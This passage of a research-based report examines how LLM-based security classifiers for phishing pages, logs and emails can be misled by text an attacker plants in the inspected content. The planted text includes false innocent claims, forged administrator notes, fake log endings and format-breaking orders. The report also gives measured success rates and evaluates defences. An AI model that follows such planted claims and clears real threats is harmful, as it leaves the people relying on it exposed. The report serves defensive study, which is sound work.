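With $p=0.5$, five runs all miss the threat only 3.1% of the time, and ten runs 0.1% of the time.

The Pillow scans didn't follow this pattern. If each of the 245 findings had the same chance of appearing in a scan, a little over one half, the second scan would have added about 60 findings instead of 32. Three scans would have found about 91% of the total and five about 98%. The actual figures were lower because some findings appeared in every scan, so a second scan couldn't add them, and others appeared so rarely that even five scans often missed them.

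Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning that the results of repeated trials vary more than they would if every item had the same chance. The beta-binomial model is a common way to describe it. Each item has its own detection chance, which stays the same from run to run, and these chances follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average chance is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The sum $\alpha+\beta$, often written $\kappa$, controls the spread. The chances all lie close to the average when $\kappa$ is large, and many lie near 0 or 1 when it is small.

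The chance that $n$ runs all miss an item chosen at random becomes

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}$$

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), ran 50 models ten times each on 50 publicly known vulnerabilities, for a total of 25,000 trials. To estimate overdispersion, it fitted a beta-binomial version of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. The estimate was $\kappa\approx6.8$.

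If $\kappa$ is the sum of the two beta parameters, as usual, an average detection chance of 50% corresponds to $\alpha=\beta=3.4$. The chance that five runs all miss is then 7.7%, about two and a half times what the simple calculation gives. For ten runs, the chance is 1.8%, nearly 20 times what the simple calculation gives.

The factors in the product show why each clean scan gives the operator less information than the one before. The first run misses with probability $3.4/6.8$, or 50%. A miss is evidence that the item is one of the harder ones, so the chance that the second run also misses is $4.4/7.8$, or 56%. After four misses, the chance that the fifth run also misses is 69%.

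The study deliberately selected 50 vulnerabilities that models detect on some runs and miss on others, so they are not a typical sample. The benchmark is useful for studying instability but can't be used to estimate how common it is. An ordinary collection would probably include many flaws that a model always finds and many that it never finds. Snyk's results suggest this, since 85% of the matched findings appeared in every run. When more vulnerabilities have a detection chance near 0 or 1, $\kappa$ is smaller and rescanning helps less. With an average detection chance of 50% and $\kappa=1$, for example, all five runs would miss a vulnerability about 25% of the time.

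### What repeated scans achieve

Repetition also gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it flags 2% of harmless items in a single run. If the operator runs it five times and flags anything that gets even one "malicious" verdict, the false positive rate rises to

$$1-0.98^5=9.6\%$$

PyPI has an estimated 73 harmless packages for each malicious one. At that ratio, about 26% of the alarms from a single run with 50% recall and a 2% false positive rate would be correct. Reporting a package to analysts if any of five runs flags it would raise recall to 96.9%, but only about 12% of the alarms would be correct.

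The operator can instead require two or more positive verdicts. The table gives the results for a classifier that flags, on average, 50% of threats and 2% of harmless items per run. The first set of results assumes that every item in a group has the same chance of being flagged, and the second lets that chance vary between items according to $\kappa=6.8$.

| Rule | Threats flagged, same chance | Threats flagged, $\kappa=6.8$ | Harmless items flagged, same chance | Harmless items flagged, $\kappa=6.8$ |
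|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 50% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| At least 1 of 5 runs | 96.9% | 92.3% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| At least 2 of 5 runs | 81.3% | 74.5% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| At least 3 of 5 runs | 50% | 50% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

If every item in a group had the same chance of being flagged, requiring two positive verdicts out of five would catch many more threats than a single run and cut false alarms by about four-fifths. With overdispersion, the rule still catches more threats but barely reduces false alarms, because a model that wrongly flags a harmless item once tends to flag it again. The last column is only an illustration, because the estimate of 6.8 comes from detections of real vulnerabilities, and false alarms may vary more or less than those do.

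Requiring a majority of three in five runs doesn't change the detection rate for a threat that the model catches 50% of the time. It raises the rate for threats caught more often than that and lowers it for threats caught less often. For example, a threat that the model catches 30% of the time would get a majority in only 16% of cases. All of these figures assume that nothing pushes the five runs toward the same verdict, as an attacker's injected text might.

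Snyk's data allow a rough check of the two-run rule. Dropping every report that appeared in only one of five scans would have removed 80 of the 161 unmatched reports and at most 24 of the 158 matched ones. The rule would have kept both the SQL injection that Snyk Code missed and the false SQL injection report that appeared in all 25 scans.

A single run can sometimes indicate which findings would recur. In the Pillow scans, the agent could judge a finding faulty more than once within the same run. Of the findings it judged faulty several times, 73.0% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% of those it judged faulty only once. An operator could rescan only for findings with few such judgements, though the number of judgements doesn't establish whether a finding is real.

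The cost of five runs needn't be a serious obstacle if the model is cheap. In Snyk's test, Opus 4.6 at medium effort cost about $0.063 per scan and Opus 4.7 about $0.356, so five scans with the older model cost less than one with the newer. The older model's findings also agreed better with the reference list. But rescanning with Opus 4.6 would have added little, because its reports hardly changed between runs. In the largest of the ten applications, its high-effort setting was perfectly stable but missed every path traversal flaw on the list in all five runs. Such flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

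Using several different models can help more than rerunning one, because one model may catch what another misses. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* compared the two approaches. Its strongest model would find an average of 26.7 of the 50 vulnerabilities in one pass. Repeated scanning with that model cost $41 to reach at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more, while a portfolio of cheap models reached the same target for under $1.

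The difference is large, but the target counts only the vulnerabilities found. A portfolio that flags whatever any member flags also collects every member's false alarms, and checking them could easily cost more in analyst time than the $40 saved. Selecting unstable cases also makes both kinds of repetition look more effective, since it leaves out flaws that no model ever finds. Neef and colleagues came across one such flaw when they had six models from five developers search Responsive Lightbox with five prompts, three times each. All 90 reports missed the known flaw.

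## How can the inspected content give the classifier instructions?

Indirect prompt injection works because the operator's instructions and the inspected item reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Rescanning offers little protection, since the model reads the attacker's text on every run.

A phishing detector's model predicts the next token from the operator's question and the page's text together. Developers can mark where the page begins and ends, and providers attach labels that distinguish the operator's text from outside material. Providers also train models to give the operator's text priority. But the model processes the labels as input too, and no separate mechanism prevents it from following instructions in the page.

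David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside an LLM, only the next token. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds rather than from its label.

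Engineers have solved similar problems in telephone networks and databases. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A standard from the 1980s ended this by moving the commands to a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). SQL injection, the database attack from Snyk's tests, has a similar fix. The program sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

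That fix doesn't work for an LLM classifier. A database can store a user's text without interpreting it, but an LLM has to interpret a file to judge it, and it does so with the same mechanism it uses to interpret its instructions.

### Where the attack came from

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to write something else, and GPT-3 followed it, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks.

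*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the attack the next day and compared it to SQL injection. Willison hoped for a version of GPT-3 that would accept instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already did this and was still vulnerable. In April 2023 Willison added that separating them in a way that fixed the problem looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of LLMs.

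Others had found the flaw earlier. Branch, Cefalu and colleagues submitted *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (2022) a week before Willison's post. Preamble claims that paper as its own in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), and dates its private report to OpenAI to 3 May 2022. Selvi, in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), also dates a private report to May, before the public examples in September.

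In Goodside's examples, the person typing the prompt was also the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect version in *Not what you've signed up for*, in which the attacker leaves text where the model will later read it. They tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions in an HTML comment, a note in the page's code that browsers don't display, changed the chatbot's answers. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it accepted the same kind of prompt from a page. Greshake and colleagues already listed automated defences such as spam detection among the possible targets.

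### Why security tools are unusually exposed

To attack a chatbot that searches the web, someone first has to get it to open a page containing their instructions. Attackers can skip this step with a security classifier, because it is designed to read what they send. Someone who builds a phishing page controls its text, code, images and usually its address, so they can include instructions to the classifier. The page still has to fool its visitors, but they won't normally see instructions placed in a code comment.

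Logs can contain an attacker's instructions even though the defender's own software writes them, because much of what it writes is a copy of what the attacker sent. When a browser requests a page, it sends the page's address and a line identifying itself, called the user agent, and the server records both. An attacker can put any text in that line.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists other fields of this kind, including usernames from login attempts, the data sent with a request, and DNS queries, which look up the address of a website. The attacker needs no password or access to the logging system. A single request can contain both an attempted break-in and a message to the model that later reviews it.

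Cloud services have the same problem. For *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) built a system in which an LLM agent investigates anyone who touches a decoy, a storage folder that no legitimate user has reason to open. The cloud provider records the names of requested files exactly as the visitor wrote them. If the decoy allows uploads, an intruder can also create files whose names are messages to the agent. The decoy therefore gives attackers another way to reach the model.

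Manivannan and Alharthi propose separating the fields the provider generates from those the visitor supplies, then shortening the visitor's fields and marking them as data before the model reads them. Their prototype uses this separation to group events into sessions, but it doesn't yet protect the model this way. Deleting the visitor's fields would be simpler, but it would destroy evidence. An attempted SQL injection, for instance, is visible mainly in the text the attacker typed.

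### Where the text can sit

*Clouding the Mirror* identifies six places on a phishing page that can hold injected text. Program files and logs add two more.

| Location | What can hold the text | Why people miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Page metadata | The title, or the summary written for search engines | A browser tab shows only the start of a long title and never shows the summary |
| Comments and scripts | Notes and code in the page's source | Browsers don't display them |
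| Invisible elements | Text set to be hidden, transparent or outside the visible area | It never appears on the screen |
| Inconspicuous visible text | Tiny print, footers, or text in nearly the same colour as the background | Visitors look elsewhere |
| Images | Words drawn into a small picture | They are hard to notice, and a search of the page's text won't find them |
| Web address | The parts before and after the site's main domain | Few people read the whole address |
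| Strings in a program | Messages and other text stored in the file | The program may never display them |
| Log fields | User agents, requested addresses, attempted usernames | They sit among thousands of routine entries |

Which of these matter depends on what the system passes to the model. A detector that receives only a screenshot won't get the comments, and one that receives only HTML won't get words inside a picture. Trimming the page may not help much. For example, the phishing detector described in the first section gives links, images and metadata the highest priority when it shortens a page, so instructions in the metadata could survive.

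Better models can also give attackers more places to put instructions. *Clouding the Mirror* found that poor image reading sometimes protected a model from text in pictures or faint print, while models with better vision could read the text and follow it. Better vision also helps a detector recognise a copied logo.

Some attacks exploit a difference between how software and a language model process code. A browser follows strict rules about where a comment or script ends. An attacker can write a fake closing marker that the browser ignores but the model treats as real. The model then treats the text after the marker as if it came from outside the page, perhaps from the operator.

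The eight locations differ in how well they hide text from an analyst. Anyone can find a comment by opening the page's source, but automated classifiers are used partly so that people don't have to inspect pages themselves. *Clouding the Mirror* didn't test how often people notice the injected text, so the claim that they miss it is based on how browsers display pages and on earlier research into how people read web addresses.

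### Four effects on the verdict

The most direct result is **a false benign verdict**, in which the model returns a valid reply with the wrong label. An LLM that summarises alerts can do similar damage without giving any label. Pandey and Bhujang found that injected text often led GPT-4o mini to leave the attack out of its summary or describe it as routine.

**A refusal** means the model, or a filter in front of it, declines to process the item. An attacker can provoke one by adding a request for violent or illegal material. A well-known phrase from earlier injection attacks may also work, because some filters reject any input that contains it. The attacker then benefits even though the model never obeys the phrase.

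**Malformed output** leaves the next program without a readable label. An attacker might inject instructions to use a different data format, new field names or a word in place of true or false. In several cases in *Clouding the Mirror*, the model's explanation still listed signs of phishing, but the reply was unusable.

**Exhaustion** uses up the time or tokens available for the reply. The text might ask the model to copy most of the page before answering, so that it reaches its limit before giving the label. Greshake and colleagues note that attackers used to slow models down with specially optimised inputs, whereas an LLM may simply follow an instruction to do something slow.

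A refusal, malformed output or resource exhaustion causes a missed threat only if the system fails open. Suppose a company's mail filter sends each linked page to an LLM and expects a field called "phishing" to contain true or false. A message links to a fake bank, and text on the page makes the model answer in the wrong format, so the field is missing. If the filter blocks messages only when the field is true, it fails open and delivers this one. A refusal or a timeout would have the same result. If the filter instead delivers messages only when the field is false, it holds the message in all three cases.

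Neither rule covers errors, so a developer can build a system that fails open without deciding to. Failing closed has drawbacks too. If the filter checks 20,000 links a day and 1% of the replies are invalid for ordinary reasons, someone has to review 200 messages a day or leave them undelivered. An attacker could add thousands more to overwhelm the reviewers or delay legitimate mail. Failing closed also doesn't catch a false benign verdict, because that reply is valid.

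*Clouding the Mirror* counts an attack as successful whenever the reply is anything other than a valid "phishing" verdict, including refusals and malformed output. For a system that fails open, the attack success rate is therefore the share of attacked pages that get through. For one that fails closed, the rate overstates missed threats, though it still counts disruptions that the operator has to deal with.

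### Commands and false claims

Inspected content can mislead the model with a command, such as to report the page as safe, or with a false claim about the page, such as that a university built it for a security exercise. Most proposals for stopping prompt injection try to separate instructions from data. Even a perfect separation would stop only the command, because the false claim is data, which the classifier has to weigh.

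Suppose a model never obeys anything written on a page. The logo, login form and address make it 90% likely that the page is phishing, which is odds of 9 to 1. The page also carries the statement about a security exercise. By Bayes' rule, the odds should become

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{phishing})}{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

If such statements are 20 times as common on harmless pages as on phishing pages, the odds of phishing fall from 9 to 0.45, a probability of 31%, and "benign" is the reasonable verdict. But attackers can copy the statement. Once it is equally common on both kinds of page, the fraction is 1 and the probability should stay at 90%. LLMs don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but one that still gives the statement the weight it deserved before attackers copied it will underestimate the probability of phishing,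 even if the page contains no command.

A model told to ignore every claim would lose useful evidence. Some pages really are training exercises, and a comment in a script may correctly explain why the script needs administrator rights. False claims can also expose an attack when they conflict with other facts, as with the supposedly German agency that had a Bulgarian bank account. The classifier has to compare a claim with something the attacker can't write, such as an independent list of the university's domains.

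There is some evidence that false claims are more dangerous than orders. In *Clouding the Mirror*, false statements about education, research or training were the most effective type of injection overall across four models, including the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Orders to adopt a different role or standard of judgement also worked. In a separate test, the injected text named a made-up organisation, and the model sometimes identified it as the brand the page represented.

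Pandey and Bhujang found that forged notes from a security administrator often got GPT-4o mini to label a malicious log entry benign, but plain orders to disregard earlier instructions never did. The model may have resisted those orders because its training covered their familiar wording, so the result doesn't show that it can tell instructions from data. The forged notes combined a claim that someone had already approved the entry with a command to mark it benign. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test the claim alone, so their results don't show which part changed the verdict. They tested only one model, on artificial logs.

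David C doubts that anyone will ever fully stop prompt injection. He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. A classifier has the power to clear an item. He recommends limiting what the system can do if the attack succeeds, and not using an LLM where the remaining risk is unacceptable. His argument is about LLMs failing to separate instructions from data, but false claims in the inspected content support the same conclusion, since a model that separated the two perfectly could still believe a false claim and clear a threat.

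### How this differs from older evasion

Attackers could fool classifiers by altering the input long before classifiers could follow instructions. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) describes earlier attacks on language models that changed a single character or replaced words with synonyms, while trying to preserve the meaning. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) is a collection of tests built from such changes, many too small for people to notice. Seok and Sohn (2024) adapted the approach to network traffic and generated altered examples to mislead ET-BERT, a model that classifies encrypted connections.

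These attacks alter the features that a model relies on, as does padding a malicious program with dummy code. Injection instead adds a message and depends on the model interpreting it. Finding an effective alteration often takes an optimisation program or many attempts, whereas anyone can write a sentence claiming that a page is a training exercise and put it on many pages. Greshake and colleagues point out that injection needs less technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model.

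Injected instructions can also make an LLM refuse to classify a file or answer in another format. A conventional classifier returns a score for whatever it receives, so altered features can normally only change that score. LLMs are still vulnerable to these older attacks too, as *Adversarial GLUE* showed for earlier language models.

A false claim, like older evasion methods such as padding, tampers with the evidence without giving the classifier an instruction. But unlike padding, it asserts something that can be verified. If a page claims that a university runs it, a system with access to the university's real domains can check the claim.

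## How well does injected text work against phishing and log classifiers?

With a plain prompt and no defences, injected text worked against GPT-5 on 40% of fake login pages and against Llama 4 Maverick on 85%. In security logs, a forged note from an administrator made GPT-4o mini label 68% of malicious entries benign, while a direct order to label them benign never worked. The two experiments that produced these rates also tested defences, and the best defence protected GPT-5 almost completely on the fake pages but helped weaker models much less.

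### Fake login pages

*Clouding the Mirror* used copies of the login pages of ten brands that phishers often imitate, including Microsoft, Amazon and WhatsApp. The researchers wrote 25 messages and tested each one in eight places on each login page, such as the title, a script comment, an invisible element and a tiny image. Each test page carried one message in one place, for a total of 2,000 pages.

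Five of the messages claimed that the page had an innocent purpose, such as university research. Eight gave the model a new role or standard of judgement, such as that of someone who knows little about computers. The other twelve were meant to disrupt the reply, four by provoking a refusal, five by changing its format or language, and three by making it needlessly long.

Four models judged every page: GPT-5 (the August 2025 version), xAI's Grok 4 Fast with reasoning switched off, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They received the HTML, a screenshot and the address, whose domain was a random string of letters. A copy of Microsoft's login page at such an address is easy to identify as phishing. Without injected text, all four models recognised all ten pages in five trials with each prompt, so ordinary mistakes can explain few of the failures with injected text.

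The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of the 2,000 pages on which the classifier failed.

| Prompt | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Detailed | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| InjectDefuser | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |

The standard prompt was little more than a question about whether the page was phishing. The detailed prompt, adapted from an earlier phishing detector, added instructions for inspecting the domain, appearance and HTML. It cut GPT-5's failures to a quarter but made Grok 4 Fast fail more often, so detailed instructions about phishing don't reliably protect a model against injection. The researchers propose a defence called InjectDefuser.

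These rates also count refusals and malformed replies as successful attacks, although a filter that blocks pages when it gets no valid verdict would still stop them. The totals don't show how many such replies there were. In one case, an injected instruction to answer as a police dog led GPT-5 to put a bark where the program expected true or false, although its explanation correctly pointed out the copied Microsoft branding and the random domain.

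The innocent claims worked best. With the standard prompt, they succeeded on 58.3% of the pages that carried them against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. Judging from the overall rate, the other 20 messages succeeded about 35% of the time against GPT-5. Text in metadata, comments and invisible elements generally worked better than text the browser displays. The brand made little difference. The gap between the most and least resistant of the ten brands was usually 11 to 17 percentage points, and part of that is chance.

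An attacker can cause some failures by changing only the address. The researchers left the HTML unchanged and put either a well-known injection phrase or phrases about security training, research or development into different parts of the address. On 200 such pages, the standard prompt failed 20.0% of the time with GPT-5, 33.5% with Grok 4 Fast, 22.0% with Llama 4 Maverick and never with Gemma 3.

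Injected text can also mislead an LLM that has a smaller job. Some detectors ask the LLM only whether a page requests a password or which brand the page represents, and leave the verdict to other software. On 40 screenshots with almost invisible text, GPT-5 failed the password question eight times and the brand question five times.

### What the defence does

InjectDefuser places the page's HTML between two markers that contain a random identifier, so an attacker can't write a matching end marker in advance. The prompt tells the model to treat everything between them as untrusted evidence. It also lists the parts of the page's address separately, so the real domain stands out from any reassuring words in front of it.

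The prompt includes a specific warning about pages that claim to be for research, education or demonstration. Three of the five innocent claims in the test were of these kinds, so the test probably somewhat overstates how well the defence would work against claims that the prompt doesn't mention.

A second component takes likely brand names from the page's title and metadata, looks up the brands' real domains in an allowlist and adds those domains to the prompt. The model can then compare the page's address with information that didn't come from the attacker. However, the attacker controls the title and metadata, and could presumably leave the brand's name out of both so that the lookup finds nothing. The allowlist also has to be kept up to date.

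Finally, a program checks the reply against the required JSON structure. It repairs small formatting errors and treats serious ones as possible signs of manipulation. This check would catch the police dog's answer, but not a well-formed reply that wrongly classifies the page as safe.

The experiment tested the three components only in combination, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Together they reduced GPT-5's failures to 5 of the 2,000 pages, while Llama 4 Maverick still failed on well over half. A likely reason for the difference is that the markers are only text in the prompt, so they help only if the model gives the operator's warning more weight than the message inside the markers.

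### Real phishing pages

The researchers also added text to 25 real phishing pages that urlscan.io, a website-scanning service, had observed on a single day. They put each of three messages (an innocent claim, a new role and a request for excessive output) in three places, making 225 variants.

With the standard prompt, GPT-5 failed on 52.0% of the variants. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 39.9% for fake pages, because a larger share of the variants carried innocent claims or new roles, the types of injected text most effective at changing a verdict. The detailed prompt lowered GPT-5's failure rate to 20.9%, and InjectDefuser lowered it to 8.9%. With InjectDefuser, the other models' failure rates ranged from 20.4% (Gemma 3) to 48.0% (Llama 4 Maverick).

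With the defence in place, GPT-5's failure rate is about 36 times as high on real pages as on fake ones, and the choice of messages can't fully explain the rise. The nine combinations of message and place used on real pages make 90 items on the ten fake pages. Even if all five of GPT-5's failures on fake pages had been among those 90, the rate would have been 5.6%, compared with 8.9% on real pages (20 of 225 variants). Real pages contain far more varied material than a template, which may make the injected text harder to recognise, but the experiment doesn't test this. The real-page rate is also a rough estimate, because all 20 failures could come from three of the 25 pages.

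Every model had identified all 25 pages correctly with every prompt before the text was added. Using only these pages isolates the effect of the injected text, but it leaves out harder pages, where the scores for "phishing" and "benign" are probably closer together and a weaker message might change the verdict.

### The cost in false positives

A defence could lower the attack success rate simply by making the model call more pages phishing. To check for this, the researchers collected 250 ordinary websites from the least visited tenth of a list of the million most popular sites. These are harder to classify than famous sites because the model is unlikely to know them.

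| Model | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 5.2% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.5% | 7.6% | 25.2% |

GPT-5 wrongly flagged three sites with InjectDefuser and four with the standard prompt, so the defence did not appear to increase its false alarms. Gemma 3 flagged a quarter of the harmless sites. Some of its improvement against injected text, from 64.7% to 36.7%, may therefore come from a general tendency to answer "phishing". In a company that checks 20,000 mostly harmless links a day, these rates would mean about 240 daily false alarms with GPT-5 and about 5,000 with Gemma 3. Even 240 is a lot of work if only a few of those links are phishing.

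InjectDefuser adds comparatively little time and expense. Its own processing took 3.1 of the 14.7 seconds that GPT-5 needed per page. It also added at least 573 tokens to the prompt, which cost about $0.0007 per page, or $14 a day for the 20,000 links.

### Forged notes in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on labelling log entries, summarising them and recommending responses. They generated 200 artificial entries for each test, of which 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection, password guessing or attempts to run commands on a server. They then added one piece of text to the attack entries, in a field that the attacker could have written, and left the harmless entries unchanged. They ran the model at temperature zero.

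The tests used four kinds of injected text. **Direct commands** told the model to ignore its instructions. **Forged authority** was a claim that an administrator or team leader had cleared the entry. **Forged structure** imitated the end of the log and added a fake final verdict. The fourth kind, a command disguised as encoded data, did not work in any test.

Pandey and Bhujang compared a plain prompt with three defences. The first marked each field with tags and told the model that the contents were data, not instructions. The second used the same tags and warning but also deleted words typical of injection attacks. The third used the tags and warning and limited the model to a fixed set of answers, which were either labels such as "benign", "suspicious" and "malicious" or a few prewritten sentences. The table shows how often the two most effective kinds of injected text succeeded.

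| Job | Injected text | Plain prompt | Marked fields | Marked fields and word filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labelling | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | Forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
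| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct commands never changed a label from malicious to benign, with or without a defence. They had some effect on the other jobs, reaching 15% on summaries with the word filter. As a rough control, the zeros suggest that GPT-4o mini rarely mislabelled these attacks by itself, so the forged note accounts for almost all of the 68% for forged authority.

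Forged structure shows how much the job matters. It changed 17% of labels but corrupted 96% of summaries, or about 115 of 120. To label an entry, the model only has to notice the attack. A summary also requires it to decide what to mention, so the attack can disappear without any false statement. Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit "benign" label in these summaries, which means that a program searching for that label would have missed the problem. (One summary they quote does say that the entry "has been classified as benign", so their count may be too strict.)

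When an attack on the recommendation task succeeded, the model advised against any action on a real intrusion. With the plain prompt, this happened for more than a third of the entries with forged authority or forged structure.

### Why fixed answers did worse than marked fields

The table's figure for forged authority is higher when the model had to choose from fixed labels (33%) than with marked fields alone (15%). Both set-ups marked the fields and gave the same warning, so one would expect the extra restriction to lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

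Pandey and Bhujang point out that restricting the model to a set of permitted answers affects only its output, after it has read the forged note. Suppose an attacker attempts an SQL injection and adds a false note of administrator approval, with an instruction to label the request "benign". The restriction protects the next program from malformed output, but it wouldn't block "benign", which is a permitted answer.

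This explains why the restriction didn't help, but not why it made things worse. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice gives the supposed administrator's opinion more influence over borderline decisions. They call the choice binary, but their list had three labels, and a model could have picked "suspicious" in borderline cases.

A simpler possibility is that the restriction turned hedged replies into "benign" ones. This can explain only part of the 18-percentage-point gap, because fewer than 8% of verdicts in any labelling test were downgraded without becoming benign. The gap, about 40 entries compared with 18, is also too large to be due to chance. The cause remains unclear, and repeating the test with another model would show whether the effect is general.

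Fixed answers did help with summaries, where they halved the success rate of forged structure compared with marked fields alone. The model can omit less when the sentence is prewritten. Averaged over all jobs and all four kinds of injected text, the success rate fell from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the word filter and 11.8% with fixed answers.

But half of that average comes from commands that almost never worked. For forged authority and forged structure alone, the four averages are 50.5%, 33.2%, 22.5% and 23.5%. An attacker would use the text that works, and against that text fixed answers did no better than the word filter. Pandey and Bhujang don't report how often each defence flagged the harmless entries, so the defences' drawbacks can't be compared as InjectDefuser's can.

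### Email classifiers

Direct commands seem to do little against email classifiers and may backfire. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) added a direct command to 1,000 phishing emails. GPT-4o then labelled 4.2% of them safe, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 1.3% and Grok-3 labelled 12.3%. The command's effect is hard to judge because the study doesn't report how many of these emails each model missed without it.

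Another test by Hasan and colleagues allows a better comparison. They started with phishing emails that all three models had caught and used GPT-4o to rewrite them in polished business language. The rewriting alone made Claude Sonnet 4 miss 12.7% of the 189 usable emails and GPT-4o miss 4.2%. The researchers then added six kinds of injected text to each rewritten email. All six stated the desired label outright, and some also imitated a supervisor or a security system.

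With the injected text, the miss rate fell to 2.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.1% for GPT-4o. If the text had made no difference, Claude would have missed about 144 of the 1,134 emails instead of 33. The text appears to have made the phishing emails easier for these two models to detect, although Hasan and colleagues present the results as evidence of vulnerability to injection. Grok-3's miss rate rose from zero to 1.6%.

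The operator's prompt can matter far more than injected text. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models with ten prompts on 2,000 artificial emails, half of them phishing, with no injected instructions. GPT-4o mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt emphasised security, but 97% when it emphasised efficiency. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so comparing models across studies that used different prompts can be misleading.

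Litvak also tried telling models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. The best such prompt reached a recall of 93.7% with a false positive rate of 3.8%. Attackers can defeat this check by registering one domain and using it for both, and on 73 emails of this kind, recall fell by up to half. The models had followed their instructions correctly, but the attacker controlled both domains. InjectDefuser is sounder in this respect because it compares the page's domain with an allowlist that the attacker can't edit.

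The low false positive rate also depended on the test data. In 98.4% of Litvak's harmless emails, the two domains matched. Real companies often send links to other domains, such as those of meeting or file-sharing services.

### Plausible claims and blunt orders

In both main experiments, a plausible false claim worked better than an order to ignore the task. The contrast was more extreme in *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which added text to 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had identified correctly. Direct orders changed none of the verdicts to benign, but a detailed story that the program belonged to a security product changed 30. A prompt warning the model not to trust such claims roughly halved the effect.

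*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* also found, with a newer model, that injected orders rarely get an alert closed. It tested Gemini 4 and a smaller flash-lite model on alerts with and without injected text in fields such as command lines. The text included orders to close the alert, a fake tool call and a request to switch off alerting. When the researchers filled half of the fields an attacker could write to, neither model closed an alert because of the text. When they filled every such field in the attack's own events, the text led the smaller model to close one alert but keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and rated the altered cases as more serious.

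Verdicts in this test also changed about 10% of the time for other reasons, so one extra closure means little. The samples are too small to show that the models are safe. With half the fields filled, only seven cases for Gemini 4 and 13 for the smaller model contained injected text. Zero failures in seven cases is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 35%, and zero in 13 with a rate as high as about 21%. The researchers call fixed, instruction-like strings a weak test, and they didn't try the plausible claims that had worked elsewhere.

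### Newer models and tailored text

Results for one model may not hold for the next. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator of an LLM analyst, calibrated to earlier publications on prompt injection. It predicted that direct commands would suppress 92% of malicious entries when the analyst had a plain prompt, but GPT-4o mini suppressed none. Their own figures for forged authority may become outdated just as quickly, since newer models could be more or less vulnerable. The models in *Clouding the Mirror* also have successors, and nobody has repeated the 2,000-page test on them.

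The page and log experiments may also underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve, because they used fixed messages not adjusted to the classifier. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested newer models against tailored emails. The models worked as email assistants that could report, archive or answer a message, click its link or hand over information. One LLM wrote the phishing emails, and another revised the first one's instructions over several rounds based on how the target model responded. The researchers excluded explicit commands and fake system messages, so the emails had to rely on false claims.

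All six target models had detected every phishing email from older public collections. Against the tailored emails, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still detected everything, but GPT-5.4 detected 45%, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.5 17% each, and Qwen3.7-Plus none. An email counted as detected if the model reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. But Gemini detected only 7 of the 11 emails tailored to Qwen. Each rate is based on 11 or 12 phishing emails, so small differences between models aren't meaningful.

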